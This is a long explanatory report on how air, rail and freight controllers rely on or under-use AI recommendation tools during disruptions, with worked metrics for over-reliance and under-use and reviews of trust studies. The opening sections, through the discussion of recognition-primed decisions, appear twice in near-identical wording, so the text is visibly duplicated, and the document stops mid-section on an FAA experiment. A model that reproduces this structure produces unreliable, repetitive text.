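# Relying on AI recommendations when transport is disrupted: over-reliance, under-use and explanation in aviation, rail and logistics

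## What people decide during a disruption, and what the tools recommend

Railways, airlines and haulage firms run to a plan that sets the times, vehicles and staff for each journey. A disruption is an unplanned event, such as a storm, a failed train or a blocked runway, that forces staff to redo much of that plan. They do this in a control room, such as an airline's operations control centre, a rail control centre or a freight dispatch office. A controller is anyone there who decides or carries out the new plan. Some controllers now use a recommendation tool, which is software that proposes a decision they can accept, change or reject.

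Rail researchers distinguish disruptions from disturbances, which are ordinary delays that staff can absorb by changing a few train times and track assignments. The boundary is blurry, but it matters when judging software because some tools offered for disruptions mostly handle disturbances.

### A broken overhead line

Suppose the overhead wire that powers electric trains comes down during the morning peak on the approach to a large city. In *How do principles for human-centred automation apply to Disruption Management Decision Support?*, Golightly and Dadashi use analyses of past disruptions and the knowledge of expert staff to set out the stages of such an event on the British network.

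The response begins when a driver reports lost power or a signaller (the person who sets signals and points to control which trains may enter each stretch of track) sees a train standing where it should be moving. The signaller immediately keeps other trains out of the section without power, since each one that enters strands more passengers. These steps may take only a few minutes, and a slow start lets the disruption spread. An incident controller, who coordinates the response, then sends repair staff and calls the emergency services if anyone is in danger.

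Replanning starts at this point, when somebody has to decide which trains turn back early and which do not run at all, find drivers and rolling stock for the new timetable, and tell the passengers. After engineers restore the wire, the service is still not normal because trains and crews are in the wrong places, and getting them back can take the rest of the day.

In practice, a major break in the wire can take many hours to fix, and Golightly and Dadashi describe repeated cycles of investigation, repair and changed plans along the way. At the busiest times, it may be better to make a temporary, safe repair that keeps a partial service running, and finish the job overnight. Whoever replans the trains is therefore working from a repair estimate that keeps changing. Software that reschedules crews and rolling stock becomes useful only at this later stage, and does little for the signaller in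 the first few minutes.

Disruption from a thunderstorm over an airline hub goes through much the same stages, except that an aircraft in the air cannot stop and wait like a train at a red signal. It must land somewhere before its fuel runs out.

### Who decides, how fast, and what they do not know

In an airline, the central figure is the operations controller, who decides which flights to delay or cancel and which aircraft flies which route. Almost none of these decisions can be made in isolation. Airways' *The Software Behind Airline Recovery* (2026) describes a simple case in which an inbound aircraft is late and the controllers find another one for its next flight. Crew control must check that the proposed crew is qualified on the new aircraft and within its working-hour limits. Flight dispatchers must redo the flight plan for the new aircraft and the current weather, and the ground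 teams need the new details. If the crew fails the check, the search for an aircraft starts again. If the weather changes during the checks, the checks have to change too.

In *Airline Disruption Management* (2022), Fogaça, Henriqson and colleagues observed how a major South American airline managed disruptions under time pressure. A dispatcher completed one flight release every twelve minutes on average, which left little time for rework. A standby crew normally had to reach the airport within 90 minutes of a call, and a crew that ran out of legal hours had to rest for twelve hours. One day, when the airline was smaller, its outgoing communications partly failed for a few hours while weather shut its main hub for two hours. The airline had passengers, crews, fuelled aircraft and runway slots, but it still cancelled flights because the paperwork did not arrive in time.

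The controllers most often lacked a reliable account of what was happening at the airports. Maintenance staff sometimes passed on incomplete or wrong diagnoses and poor estimates of repair time. Airport teams, absorbed in a problem, forgot to report it. One of the airline's own remedies, "priority operations", made this worse. Most of the staff at a small airport drop their other work to turn one aircraft round, which can save ten minutes of a thirty-minute stop, but updates to the flight-status system have to wait. The data is therefore least complete where the operation is under most strain, and a tool that reads the same system will have the same gap. *Modelling and Simulation of Decision-making Processes in Airline Operations Control*, a simulation study from Delft, indicates that missing information could create unnecessary tasks for other controllers and lead the airline into costlier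 recovery plans.

Air traffic flow managers match the number of flights, across all airlines, heading for an airport or a piece of airspace to the number it can take. They do this by assigning departure and arrival slots, holding flights on the ground or rerouting them. They have fewer options once a flight has taken off, because they can no longer hold it at the gate, so they must act on a forecast of the storm. They also cannot see the details of each airline's plans. Fogaça and colleagues report that when several large airports close at once, all the airlines send their diverted flights to the same few airports that can handle them. For this reason, the South American airline kept its own team inside the national flow centre to hear of closures early and ask for special clearances.

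On the railway, signallers and train dispatchers have the tightest deadlines because they decide which train goes first. In Sweden, they often have about one minute to weigh alternatives, according to Josyula (2024) in *Machine learning based decision-support for train traffic disturbance management*. Incident controllers have more time but can see less of what is happening. In Britain, according to Golightly and Dadashi, they coordinate largely by telephone, so they pass around parts of a plan and each person uses experience to work out what comes next.

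Job titles don't reliably show who makes the decision. In *Differences and similarities in European railway disruption management practices* (2018), Schipper and Gerrits report on visits to control rooms in five countries in 2015 and 2016. National centres chose the alternative service in the Netherlands, Belgium and Denmark, while regional centres made most of the choices in Germany. Austria split the job between local and long-distance traffic. The Dutch had a ready-made plan for almost every kind of blockage on every line. Denmark had around thirty such plans and often revised them, and Belgian controllers mostly improvised. A new tool would therefore have to fit with set plans in the Netherlands and with a team's habits in Belgium.

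Freight planners and dispatchers decide which loads move first, what carries them, and which customers must wait. They often have hours to decide where a signaller has minutes, but drivers' legal hours and customers' delivery slots limit their options, and they seldom know when the road or line will reopen. Rail freight also depends on the priority others give it. Schipper and Gerrits found that Belgian rules put most passenger services ahead of freight, while a German operator could raise a cargo train's priority by buying it express status. Neither they nor Fogaça and colleagues studied a freight office from the inside, so their findings apply to freight only by analogy.

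### Deciding by recognition

When people have only a minute to decide, or face six problems at once, they draw on past experience instead of using the textbook method of listing the options, scoring each one and taking the best. The psychologist Gary Klein described this in his recognition-primed decision model. An expert notices cues that match a past situation. The match gives the expert a sense of which cues matter, a plausible goal, an expectation of what will happen next and a course of action that usually works. The expert imagines taking that action and, if they foresee no problems, takes it. Events that depart from the expectation suggest that the expert has misread the situation.

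Fogaça and colleagues applied this model to their airline, which flew around 900 flights a day to 130 destinations with just over 100 aircraft. About 100 people in 13 specialities staffed its control centre. The researchers spent more than 240 hours there over four visits, by day and by night, and asked eight experienced managers and specialists to reconstruct the hardest disruptions of their careers.

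In one observed case, operations controllers acted quickly because they recognised a familiar kind of problem for the network. Bad weather had closed several airports, and a captain was diverting to one close to the original destination, from which the airline could take the passengers on by road. The plan was sound for that flight, but the crew then warned that its daily hours were running out. The controllers at once asked the aircraft to return to the hub. Landing at the nearby airport would have stranded the crew and aircraft for at least twelve hours in a place with no accommodation, and the airline needed the aircraft for four more flights that night.

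In another case they cancelled an on-time flight that was ready to leave the hub, sent over 100 passengers to a hotel, and flew the aircraft empty to another airport. From there it flew a series of evening flights that got more than 500 people home on schedule.

Controllers rarely devised wholly new solutions. They combined small strategies that they or their colleagues had used before, and occasionally added a new one. When a freighter's landing gear collapsed and the aircraft blocked the main hub's only runway for days, the centre moved flights, crews and mechanics to smaller airports nearby and ran shuttles between them and the hub. This was expensive but it worked, and the airline later adopted it as a formal plan for all its hubs.

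Expertise was also spread across many roles. Fogaça and colleagues counted 17 functions involved in managing disruptions, and some of them settled problems without telling the operations controller. Earlier simulator experiments by Bruce and Gray had suggested that controllers first try solutions from their own background, so that a former crew scheduler starts by moving crews. Fogaça and colleagues did not see this, which they attribute to the mix of backgrounds in each team. That seems plausible to me for teams, but it may not apply to a controller working alone at a screen.

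## What people decide during a disruption, and what the tools recommend

Railways, airlines and haulage firms run to a plan that sets the times, vehicles and staff for each journey. A disruption is an unplanned event, such as a storm, a failed train, a blocked runway or flooded track, that forces staff to redo a substantial part of that plan. They do this in a control room, such as an airline's operations control centre, a rail control centre or a freight dispatch office. A controller is anyone there who decides or carries out the new plan. Some controllers now use a recommendation tool, which is software that proposes a decision they may accept, change or reject.

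Rail researchers distinguish disruptions from disturbances, which are ordinary delays that staff can absorb by adjusting a few train times and tracks. The line between the two is blurry, but it matters when judging software, because some tools offered for disruptions mostly handle disturbances.

### A broken overhead line

Suppose the overhead wire that powers electric trains comes down during the morning peak on the approach to a large city. In *How do principles for human-centred automation apply to Disruption Management Decision Support?*, Golightly and Dadashi use analyses of past disruptions and the knowledge of expert staff to set out the stages of such an event on the British network.

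The response starts when a driver reports lost power or a signaller (the person who sets signals and points to control which trains may enter each stretch of track) sees a train standing where it should be moving. The signaller immediately keeps other trains out of the section without power, since each one that enters strands another trainload of people. These steps may take only a few minutes, and a slow start lets the disruption spread. An incident controller, who coordinates the whole response, then sends repair staff and calls the emergency services if anyone is in danger.

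The actual replanning starts at this point. Staff have to decide which trains to turn back early and which to cancel, find drivers and rolling stock for the new timetable, and tell the passengers. Service is still not normal after engineers repair the wire, because trains and crews are in the wrong places and staff have to move them back.

In practice, the sequence is less orderly. A major break in the wire can take many hours to fix, and Golightly and Dadashi describe repeated cycles of investigation, repair and changed plans. At the busiest times it may be better to make a temporary, safe repair that keeps a partial service running, and finish the job overnight. Whoever replans the trains is therefore working from a repair estimate that keeps changing. Software that reschedules crews and rolling stock becomes useful only at this later replanning stage, and does little for the signaller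 in the first few minutes.

The disruption from a thunderstorm over an airline hub goes through much the same stages, except that an aircraft in the air cannot stop and wait as a train can at a red signal. It must land somewhere before its fuel runs out.

### Who decides, how fast, and what they do not know

In an airline, the central figure is the operations controller, who decides which flights to delay or cancel and which aircraft flies which route. Almost all of these decisions depend on others. Airways' *The Software Behind Airline Recovery* (2026) describes a simple case in which an inbound aircraft is late and the controllers find another one for its next flight. Crew control must check that the proposed crew is qualified and within its working rules. Flight dispatchers, who prepare the flight plan, must reassess the flight for the new aircraft and current conditions, and the ground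 teams need the new details. If the crew fails the check, the controllers must look for an aircraft again, and if conditions change in the meantime, the checks must be repeated.

Fogaça, Henriqson and colleagues observed this work at a major South American airline and described its time constraints in *Airline Disruption Management* (2022). A dispatcher completed one flight release every twelve minutes on average, which left little time to redo any. A standby crew normally had to reach the airport within 90 minutes of a call, and a crew at the end of its duty had to rest for twelve hours. One day, when the airline was smaller, its outgoing communications failed for a few hours while weather shut the main hub for two hours. The airline cancelled flights because it lacked the paperwork, even though it had passengers, crews, fuelled aircraft and airport slots.

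The controllers often lacked reliable information about what was happening at the airports. Maintenance staff sometimes passed on incomplete or wrong diagnoses and poor estimates of repair time. Airport teams became absorbed in a problem and forgot to report it. One of the airline's own remedies, "priority operations", made this worse. Most of the staff at a small airport drop their other work to turn one aircraft round, which can save ten minutes of a thirty-minute stop but delays updates to the flight-status system. The data is therefore incomplete just where the operation is under strain, and a tool that reads the same system will have the same gap. *Modelling and Simulation of Decision-making Processes in Airline Operations Control*, a simulation study from Delft, suggests that missing information could create unnecessary tasks for other controllers and lead the airline into costly recovery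 plans.

Air traffic flow managers work across airlines, matching the number of flights heading for an airport or a piece of airspace to its capacity. They do this by assigning slots, holding flights on the ground or rerouting them. Because flights can only be held on the ground before they leave, flow managers must often act hours ahead, using a forecast of the storm. They also can't be sure where each airline will send its diverted flights. Fogaça and colleagues report that when several large airports close at once, the airlines all turn to the same few airports that can handle the diverted flights. The South American airline kept its own team inside the national flow centre to hear of closures early and ask for special clearances.

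On the railway, signallers and train dispatchers, who decide which train goes first, have the tightest deadlines. Josyula (2024), in *Machine learning based decision-support for train traffic disturbance management*, writes that there is very little time to weigh alternatives in Sweden, for example one minute. Incident controllers may have longer, but they lack a single picture of events. In Britain, according to Golightly and Dadashi, much of the coordination happens by telephone, so people pass on parts of a plan and each person uses experience to work out what will happen next.

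Job titles don't reliably show who makes the decision. Schipper and Gerrits visited control rooms in five countries in 2015 and 2016 for *Differences and similarities in European railway disruption management practices* (2018). National centres chose the alternative service in the Netherlands, Belgium and Denmark, regional centres made most of these choices in Germany, and Austria split the job between local and long-distance traffic. The Dutch had a ready-made plan for almost every kind of disruption on every line. Denmark had around thirty such plans and often revised them, while Belgian controllers stressed improvisation. A new tool would therefore be used alongside set plans in the Netherlands and a team's habits in Belgium.

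Freight planners and dispatchers decide which loads move first, what carries them, and which customers wait. They often have hours to decide, where a signaller has minutes, although drivers' legal hours and customers' delivery slots also limit their options. They seldom know when the road or line will reopen. Rail freight is also subject to priority rules. Schipper and Gerrits found that Belgian rules put most passenger services ahead of freight, while a German operator could buy express status for a cargo train to move it up the queue. Neither they nor Fogaça and colleagues studied a freight office from the inside, so their findings apply to freight only by analogy.

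### Deciding by recognition

People who have only a minute to decide, or six problems at once, rely on past experience rather than the textbook method of listing the options, scoring each one and taking the best. The psychologist Gary Klein described this in the recognition-primed decision model. An expert notices cues that match a past situation. The match gives the expert a sense of which cues matter, a plausible goal, an expectation of what will happen next and a course of action that usually works. The expert imagines taking that action and, if no problems appear, takes it. Events that differ from the expectation suggest that the expert has misread the situation.

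Fogaça and colleagues applied this model to their airline, which flew around 900 flights a day to 130 destinations with just over 100 aircraft. About 100 people in 13 specialities staffed its control centre. The researchers spent more than 240 hours there over four visits, by day and by night, and asked eight experienced managers and specialists to reconstruct the hardest disruptions of their careers.

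One case they observed fits the model well. Bad weather had closed several airports, and a captain was diverting to one close to the original destination, from which the airline could take the passengers on by road. The crew then warned that its daily hours were running out. The captain's plan was sound for that one flight, but the operations controllers recognised a familiar kind of problem for the network and at once asked the aircraft to return to the hub. At the nearby airport, the crew and aircraft would have been stuck for at least twelve hours with no accommodation, and the airline needed the aircraft for four more flights that night.

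In another case, the airline cancelled an on-time flight that was ready to leave the hub, sent over 100 passengers to a hotel, and flew the aircraft with a new crew to an airport an hour away. There the aircraft operated a series of evening flights that let more than 500 people reach their destinations on schedule.

Controllers rarely came up with wholly new solutions. They combined small strategies that had worked before, and occasionally added a new one. For example, when a freighter's landing gear collapsed and blocked the main hub's only runway for days, the centre moved flights, crews and mechanics to smaller airports nearby and ran shuttles between them and the hub. This was expensive but it worked, and the airline later adopted it as a formal plan for all its hubs.

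Expertise was also spread across many roles. Fogaça and colleagues counted 17 functions involved in managing disruptions, and people in some of these functions resolved problems without telling the operations controller. Earlier experiments by Bruce and Gray had suggested that controllers first look for solutions from their own background, so that a former crew scheduler starts by moving crews. Fogaça and colleagues did not see this tendency, and they attribute its absence to the mix of backgrounds in the team. It is therefore still unclear whether a controller working alone with a screen would show it.

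These findings show how controllers decide, but much less about how well they decide. Accounts of the hardest cases came from memory, and the researchers did not compare the chosen plans with the ones the controllers rejected. Recognition can also mislead controllers when a new situation looks like an old one but differs in an important detail.

### Inside a recommendation tool

Software usually works out its answer differently from people. A typical tool first projects current positions and delays forward to find conflicts, such as two trains due on the same single track at the same time. It then searches for plans that remove the conflicts. On the railway, the basic moves are to change a train's times, switch it to another track or let a different train go first. An airline tool can delay or cancel flights, swap aircraft and call in reserve crews, but it must reject any plan that breaks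 a hard rule, such as a limit on crew hours. Twenty conflicts with two possible orders each already give about a million combinations, so many tools use shortcuts that find a good plan quickly without proving it is the best.

The last job is ranking, which needs a cost function, a formula that turns each plan into one number. For a plan *p* it might be

$$C(p) = w_1 D(p) + w_2 M(p) + w_3 X(p)$$

where *D* is the forecast delay in minutes, *M* the number of missed connections and *X* the number of cancellations. The weights *w* set the price of each, and people choose them. The tool recommends the plan with the lowest total.

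Changing how delay is measured can reverse a tool's recommendation. The algorithm behind Josyula's study is designed to minimise final delays of more than three minutes. If one plan makes a single train eight minutes late and another makes four trains three minutes late each, the first has less total delay, eight minutes against twelve. The algorithm would still recommend the second, because none of its delays exceeds three minutes. A controller who thinks the recommendation is wrong may be weighing the delays differently.

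Optimisation software runs this search again for each situation under explicit rules, so engineers can trace a strange result to a rule, a weight or a bad input. Its "best" plan is best only given the factors in the model, which may not include a hotel shortage at the diversion airport.

A learned model instead extracts a pattern from past or simulated cases. Josyula trained one on 194,863 conflicts from 18,000 simulated disturbances on a line in southern Sweden. In the intended design, the model might assign 64% confidence to Train A and 36% to Train B. The dispatcher chooses between them, and a conventional algorithm works out details such as a 120-second wait for Train B. The training answers came from an existing rescheduling algorithm, and Josyula assumed that dispatchers would prefer them. The 64% therefore reflects how strongly that algorithm's past choices point to Train A, not the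 chance that passengers will be better off. Josyula left disruptions, crews and rolling stock out of the study. In Germany, Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025) presents research on a model that learns scheduling by trial and reward.

Language-model assistants work mainly on text. They can read a warning, find the matching procedure and draft a message, but they do not search timetables by themselves. ATC News' *Incheon Airport’s Integrated Airport Operations Center cuts weather warning response time* (2026) describes a trial of a similar system in South Korea. An AI agent reads live weather warnings and news alongside the airport's procedures, proposes next steps and drafts alerts to staff. The airport and its supplier, SITA, say the agent cut the time to respond to a weather warning by up to 65%. That figure comes from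 the supplier and does not measure how often the proposed steps were right.

### From printed graphs to advice every minute

Adoption in 2025 and 2026 is very uneven, even between neighbouring countries. Germany has one of the more advanced rail tools, ADA-PMB, which belongs to DB InfraGO, the Deutsche Bahn company that runs the national track network. According to Railway Gazette's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*, it started as a pilot on Berlin's suburban railway, the S-Bahn, in 2020 and is now active in four regions. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* explains that the tool combines optimisation, rules of thumb and machine learning to produce recommendations every minute, while the dispatcher or signaller remains responsible for the final decision and the safety check. Deutsche Bahn's 2024 conference presentation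 *ADA-PMB & KI Dispo* indicates that dispatchers previously had no system support for detecting conflicts, and also mentions their heavy workload under time pressure.

Richta (2025), of DB InfraGO, describes ADA-PMB as support for routine dispatching. Deutsche Bahn's *Artificial intelligence at DB* uses broader wording and presents the company's S-Bahn software as a tool for disruptions, but its example is a disturbance, in which a school class boards slowly and delays one train before a single-track section. The software lets dispatchers play a recommendation forward like a video clip before they decide, which is close to what Klein's experts do in their heads.

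According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Artificial Intelligence in the Capacity and Traffic Management System*, most German planning and dispatching is still largely manual. In January 2024, Josyula reported that dispatchers at the Malmö centre in Sweden rescheduled trains with a pen and printed train graphs. Three other Swedish centres had electronic support, but dispatchers there still resolved conflicts themselves. Automatic route setting, which sets signals and points for trains, is a simpler and much older form of automation. It is routine, although some signallers have switched it off. According to Nugent's *Industry-first integration enables railway operators and maintainers to plan together* (2026), the supplier Resonate has connected its traffic management software in Scotland and on Britain's Western route to its system for planning engineering work.

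Figures for airlines sound higher but are less informative. Macaulay's *AI Takes Flight* (2026), a talk for the airlines' trade body IATA, put the share of airlines using AI in core operations at 63%, and listed old systems and poorly connected data among the obstacles. "Core operations" could cover much more than recovery from disruptions. GE Aerospace says major US airlines use its software to repair disrupted networks, according to CAPA's *Major US airlines use our network recovery solver software*. WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026) reported in September that the Federal Aviation Administration had launched SMART, an AI system for flight routes that leaves the final decision with controllers. For freight, Progressive Railroading's *Tracsis deploys dispatch tech on Watco railroads* (2026) reports computer-aided dispatching on American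 short lines, but such software does not necessarily make recommendations.

### Trust, reliance and the two errors

The terms for how controllers use their tools come from general research on automation. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse, which is over-reliance on automation, from disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on the people who do it.

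Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), asked why people misuse and disuse automation, and argued that trust plays a large part. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which here means acting on the tool's recommendation. A person can have one without the other. A controller may trust a tool but have no time to open it, or doubt it but accept its plan anyway at the end of a six-hour shift.

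Their examples come from outside the control room. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

Recommendation tools allow more precise definitions of over-reliance and under-use, because a recommendation can usually be compared with the plan the person would have made alone. Over-reliance means accepting a recommendation that is worse than that plan, and under-use means rejecting or ignoring one that is better. A controller who accepts a poor recommendation has therefore not over-relied on the tool if their own plan would have been worse.

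The South American cases can illustrate both over-reliance and under-use if we add an imaginary tool. Suppose the tool accounts for distances but not crew hours, and recommends the diversion to the nearby airport. A controller who would otherwise have called the aircraft back to the hub over-relies on the tool by accepting the recommendation, and loses the aircraft for the night. Now suppose the tool recommends cancelling the punctual flight to rescue the evening's other departures. A controller who mistakes this for a software fault and rejects it under-uses the tool, and some 500 passengers miss their journeys to spare about 100.

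Calibration is the match between how much people trust or rely on a tool and how good the tool is in the case at hand. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the automation can do, and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They use "resolution" for how precisely a person's trust follows changes in the automation's ability. For example, a dispatcher may have learned, correctly, that a tool handles late trains well. The dispatcher's trust has poor resolution if it stays just as high when the overhead line comes down and the tool's forecast depends on a guess about the repair.

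## Measuring whether people rely on the tool at the right times

The acceptance rate, the share of a tool's recommendations that controllers follow, is the easiest figure to collect. It is a poor measure of whether controllers rely on the tool at the right times, because they can reach the same rate by accepting good recommendations or bad ones.

### Four outcomes and two rates

Over-reliance and under-use are two of the four possible outcomes of a recommendation. The table shows how often each outcome occurred in two imaginary control rooms. Each room received 200 recommendations, of which 160 were better than the controllers' own plans ("good") and 40 were worse ("bad").

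| | Good recommendation | Bad recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Correct acceptance: room A 125, room B 100 | Over-reliance: room A 5, room B 30 |
| Rejected | Under-use: room A 35, room B 60 | Correct rejection: room A 35, room B 10 |

Each error has its own rate:

$$\text{over-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{bad recommendations accepted}}{\text{all bad recommendations}}$$

$$\text{under-use rate} = \frac{\text{good recommendations rejected}}{\text{all good recommendations}}$$

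Both rooms accepted 130 recommendations, an acceptance rate of 65%. But room A's over-reliance rate is 5 in 40, or 12.5%, while room B's is 30 in 40, or 75%. Room A's under-use rate is 35 in 160, about 22%, while room B's is 60 in 160, or 37.5%. Room B's staff make more of both errors, so they need help telling good recommendations from bad ones. Urging them to trust the tool more, or less, would reduce one error but increase the other.

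The over-reliance rate should be the share of bad recommendations that staff accept. If it were a share of all 200 recommendations, it would fall whenever the supplier improved the tool, even if staff still accepted three in every four bad ones. Because there are few bad recommendations, however, the rate is imprecise. If staff accept five of 40 bad recommendations, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 26%, and a control room may need months to collect those 40 cases.

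Some cases don't fit the table neatly. When the recommendation matches the plan the controller already had in mind, neither error is possible. These cases need a separate count because they raise the acceptance rate without anyone relying on the tool. A controller who changes part of a recommendation has overridden it, and the changed plan should be compared with the original recommendation. Both rates also give a lost minute the same weight as a stranded aircraft. Recording how much better or worse each recommendation was, in minutes or passengers, would capture the difference.

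Researchers do not all define the errors this way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice. Ten treated any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person's first answer was also wrong. Another ten followed a 2023 proposal by Schemmer and colleagues and looked only at cases where either the person or the AI, but not both, was right at first. These ten reported "relative AI reliance", which is 100% minus the under-use rate, and "relative self-reliance", which is 100% minus the over-reliance rate. Room A would score about 78% on the first measure and 87.5% on the second.

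Disruptions rarely have a single right answer, so whether a decision counts as over-reliance can depend on the definition used. Suppose a controller's own plan would strand 300 passengers overnight, the tool's plan 200 and the best possible plan 100. An evaluator who compares the tool's plan only with the best one would record over-reliance if the controller accepted it, even though accepting it stranded 100 fewer people than the controller's own plan would have.

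### The plan that nobody ran

After a real disruption, unlike in the example, nobody knows which recommendations were good, because the control room ran only one plan. Controllers who reject a recommendation to turn trains back at an earlier station never see what would have happened if they had accepted it.

Over-reliance is harder to investigate than under-use. When a controller rejects a recommendation, both plans are at least on record, because the tool logged one and the railway ran the other. But a controller who accepts a recommendation may never have formed a plan of their own, even in outline, to compare it with. Override records, in freight as elsewhere, cover only rejections. Results can also mislead, because a plan that assumed a two-hour repair may have been the right choice at the time, even if the repair took six hours.

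Evaluators have four main ways to fill the gap, and each leaves part of it open.

A simulator can replay the recorded disruption with each plan in turn. Once the simulator exists, this takes little effort, and the evaluator can repeat the run with several plausible repair times so that the result reflects the quality of the decision instead of luck. But a simulator built on the tool's own cost function will nearly always score the tool's plan higher, so the evaluator needs an independent one that includes what the tool leaves out, such as crew hours or hotel rooms. Even then, the evaluator has to guess how other airlines, drivers and passengers would have reacted to a plan they never saw.

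Expert panels can weigh factors that simulators leave out. The fairest method is to give experienced controllers both plans and the information available at the time, without telling them which plan came from the tool or how the day ended. But panels are slow, and their members may disagree. Members may also prefer familiar plans, since experts decide largely by recognition, and this would hide under-use in cases where the tool had found a new and better plan. Having two panels judge the same cases separately would at least show how much the verdicts depend on who is on the panel.

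Recording the controller's own plan before showing the recommendation makes it possible to tell whether an accepted recommendation changed the decision. This is standard in laboratories, and Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of their 22 experiments. It doesn't show which plan was better, so evaluations outside the laboratory still need a simulator or a panel to judge that. It also takes time, which a signaller with one minute to decide does not have. Asking for a plan first also changes the behaviour being measured, because it is a form of "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they rely on advice. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved reliance. Controllers may therefore judge when to rely on the tool better during the evaluation than on an ordinary shift.

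With randomised display, the tool computes a recommendation every time but shows it in only a random half of cases, and the evaluator compares delays and cancellations between the halves. This avoids having to judge individual plans. The evaluator can also use the hidden cases to see how often controllers choose the tool's plan unprompted. If they match it in 50% of hidden cases and 65% of visible ones, the tool changed their choice in far fewer cases than the 65% acceptance rate suggests. The method estimates the tool's average effect on real services, but it cannot show which acceptances were mistakes. Because one decision affects the next, the evaluator has to randomise whole shifts or whole events, and because large disruptions are rare and vary widely, a clear result takes a long time. Managers may also reasonably refuse to hide a recommendation that bears on safety.

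Evaluators can ask staff for their own plans in a small random sample of less urgent decisions, then replay each plan and the tool's recommendation in an independent simulator. A panel can judge the cases where the simulator leaves out something important.

### What people say and what they do

Because reliance is hard to score, evaluators often ask people how much they trust the tool. Eurocontrol, the European air navigation safety organisation, developed a questionnaire for this called the SHAPE Automation Trust Index (SATI), described in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Goillau, Kelly and colleagues, 2003). Air traffic controllers rate their overall trust from 0 to 100% before and after a day of simulated traffic. Afterwards, they also rate seven qualities that may contribute to trust, including the tool's reliability, its accuracy and how well they understand it. Further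 questions cover their trust in colleagues, pilots, other equipment and themselves.

The team tried SATI in two simulations in late 2000, with four controllers in the first and twenty in the second. The second simulator had technical faults, and the average trust scores were low, as would be expected. But the controllers objected to the idea behind the scale. In a follow-up questionnaire, 78% agreed that they either trusted automation or did not, and that "57% trust" meant nothing to them, although the same proportion agreed that they had varying degrees of confidence in it. Just over half said they needed a minimum level of trust before using a tool, and they set it at 99.95% to 100% reliability. The psychologist Neville Moray, who reviewed the work, suggested also asking controllers how many failures they had seen in the past month, to separate experience from wishful thinking.

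Trust was also only one reason controllers used or ignored a tool. Some controllers ignored a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft because they doubted its reliability, and others because they did not find it useful. Goillau and colleagues had hoped to compare SATI scores with behaviour, such as how often controllers opened a tool's window, but could not because of the technical faults and the small number of participants. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, lists SATI as suitable for simulations and operational trials.

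*Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes controllers who continuously assess whether colleagues, institutions and tools deserve their trust. This is compatible with the earlier account of trust as a yes-or-no decision if controllers keep revisiting that decision. A score taken at the end of the day could then easily miss the moment when a controller stopped trusting the tool.

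Even an accurate trust score is hard to interpret on its own. Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003), in a companion volume also called *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, point out that people are right to distrust an unreliable system, so a campaign to raise trust scores could make their trust match the system's reliability less closely.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a US Army experiment that compared aviators' stated trust in automation with their behaviour. The 17 army aviators tested had an average of almost 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four trials of about five minutes on a computer simulation, handling four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and answering communications. They could hand any task to automation, which was 70%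 reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial they completed a 12-item checklist by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), which asks for agreement with statements such as "I am wary of the system". Meanwhile, the software recorded three kinds of behaviour:

- delegation, when an aviator switched on the automation without a prompt
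- compliance, when an aviator switched it on after a prompt
- reliance, the share of time for which it stayed on.

Scores on the two trust questionnaires rose together, with each extra point on the general measure associated with 1.38 more points on the checklist (p = .047, just below the conventional .05 threshold for statistical significance). Neither questionnaire predicted reliance (all p > .48), delegation or compliance. Ranes and colleagues give no coefficients for the links between trust and use, so the size of any effect is unknown.

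The situation predicted behaviour much better. Aviators delegated tracking and resource management more often than the other tasks, and they followed prompts more often when their workload was high. Those who started the automation themselves also tended to leave it on for longer (β = 0.309, against 0.193 for prompted use). Ten percentage points more time with the automation on was associated with a task score 1.06 points higher. Yet the behavioural records show that aviators used the automation about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%, which the questionnaires could not have revealed.

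Trust may still affect use. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate link. The automation also took over tasks, whereas a recommendation tool proposes a plan and leaves the decision to a person, so the result may not carry over. The checklist is probably not the reason for the result, because McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested it in two studies and found it a valid and reliable measure of trust in AI. But since it measures an attitude, a control room also has to record what people do if it is to measure reliance.

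### An experiment with known answers

An experimenter can avoid the problem of the missing comparison by inventing a task in which every option has a known score. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017) did this for the Federal Aviation Administration in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*. Their experiment imitated the work of traffic flow managers, but the participants were 16 volunteers from the agency's technical centre who had never done the job.

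Each participant worked through ten scenarios. In each one, severe weather had closed the planned route of five flights, and the participant had four minutes to choose a new route for every flight from six alternatives. The researchers gave each route a score:

$$S = 8.1(70 - W) + 14(20 - O) + 9(20 - N) + 7.4(20 - T)$$

Here *W* is the severity of the weather, *O* the number of aircraft in the participant's own airspace, *N* the number in the neighbouring airspace and *T* the delay in minutes. The researchers based the weights on their knowledge of the job and on input from specialists. Participants knew how the score worked but had to click on a route and wait three seconds to see its details. Checking all six routes for all five flights would have used 90 of the 240 seconds.

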